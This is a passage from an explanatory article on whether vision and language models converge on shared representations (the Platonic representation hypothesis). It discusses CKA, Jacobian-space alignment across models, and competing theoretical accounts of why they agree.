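If two representations put all distances in the same order, they also have identical spanning trees, but identical trees don't imply identical neighbors, or vice versa. In its idealized form, the Platonic hypothesis is that representations meet the first criterion on this list, but the main evidence for it is partial agreement on the last. Much of the dispute comes from treating results about one criterion as results about another.

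Perhaps CKA between vision and language models is low only because one of them stretches the large distances, while both put all distances in the same order. Shi and colleagues show that a difference in training objectives can cause this. In an idealized setting, one learner ends up with squared distances D and the other, trained with a different objective, with 2(1 − exp(−D/(2t))), where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 in the first learner become 1.26 and 1.96 in the second. Their order is the same, but the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.6, and CKA between the learners is below 1.

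For 136 pairs of actual vision and language models, the team first fitted a straight line from one model's squared distances to the other's, then allowed any curve that preserves the order of the distances. The curve explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy than the line did, so the models differ in which inputs they place closer together, not only in how they scale the distances.

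### Agreement up to a rotation

Linear CKA between centered representations is 1 only if they differ by a rotation and a change of scale. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for such a rotation, but between vectors that describe how activations affect a model's output. For each word t they computed

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

Here uₜ is the vector the model uses to score the word at its last layer, and J describes how a small change at an earlier layer affects the last layer, averaged over many texts. The result is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word.

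With 1,456 words as the inputs, debiased CKA between language models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. For shuffled words, it was 0.002. The last-layer vectors alone gave 0.64, so the layers in between add to the agreement. CKA increased with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then leveled off.

The same method works for an image classifier, with its classes in place of words. The team used 19 vision Transformers trained to sort photos into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, without any text. They fitted a rotation between a language model's vectors and a classifier's vectors on nearly 600 class names, then tested it on 120 other classes. Adding a language model's rotated vector for a class to the classifier's activations multiplied the odds of that class by about 20. The method also worked in reverse, and for all 437 pairs of models.

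A rotation achieved 84 to 85 percent of the effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch directions, but neither came close to the effect of the receiving model's own vector. On a logarithmic scale, the rotated vectors had only 20 to 23 percent of that vector's effect. Two-thirds of the increase also went to related classes, so most of what transfers is again coarse. The target class rose more than every related class in 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent by chance.

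Classifiers trained without text still depend on language through their labels. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English words, so people had already sorted the photos by named concepts. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without such labels, don't show this kind of agreement. With a classifier added on top, they matched language models no better than networks with random layers did. Yet their activations are similar to those of language models, so similar activations don't guarantee that two models use them in similar ways.

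### One model of reality?

The theoretical case for the Platonic hypothesis uses an idealized world. Huh and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. A photo or a caption records each event, and different events always produce different records.
2. A model learns to tell records of events that happened close together in time from records of unrelated events.
3. The ideal solution makes the dot product of two records equal to their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. This is log(P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))), where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If they do so four times as often as chance, it is log 4, or about 1.39.
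4. Because each event has exactly one photo and one caption, the probabilities are the same for photos, captions and the events themselves. An ideal vision model and an ideal language model therefore have the same Gram matrix, up to a constant.

Centering removes the constant, so linear CKA between these ideal models would be exactly 1.

Huh and colleagues derived one set of similarities between colors from how often the colors occur together in photos, and another set from language models. Both sets gave roughly the same layout of colors, which also resembles how people perceive them.

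"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" raises one main reservation about its own argument, which is that images and text don't carry all the same information. A caption can't convey everything about seeing a total solar eclipse, and no photo can express "I believe in the freedom of speech." The paper suggests that vision and language models would then align only up to a limit set by the information that images and text share. This weaker version of the hypothesis is hard to refute, since almost any plateau in alignment could be that limit.

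Bangachev and colleagues doubt the third step too. They know of no evidence that real models, which have at most a few thousand dimensions, could even approximately reproduce the table of mutual information, which covers billions of items. Popular image-text models adjust a scaling constant during training, which changes the ideal solution. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to models trained in other ways, including most language models.

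Another proposed explanation is that each input has a small set of attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and its representation is a weighted sum of one vector per attribute, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every model, but the weights, vectors and noise differ. If a model's vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, the dot product of two inputs' representations depends mostly on the attributes the inputs share.

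Suppose input 1 has four attributes and shares three of them with input 2 and the fourth with input 3. A model that weights all attributes equally gives cosines of 0.75 and 0.25. Another model puts more weight on the fourth attribute, and its cosines are 0.6 and 0.4. Input 2 is the nearest neighbor in both models, although the geometry differs. This would explain why neighbor overlap is more consistent than CKA. (If the fourth attribute had more than half of the weight, the neighbors would change too.)

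To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Neighbor overlap was usually higher between these sparse features than between the original activations, especially for pairs of models with different modalities. They also found that text models represent common words more similarly than rare ones, as one would expect if models trained on less data have noisier representations. They tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

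If this account is right, vision and language models agree because the same attributes matter for photos and for text. That is a weaker similarity than sharing a statistical model of reality. The attributes could come from the world itself or from people, who choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption. People made those choices for every photo and caption in these comparisons, so the results can't distinguish the two sources.
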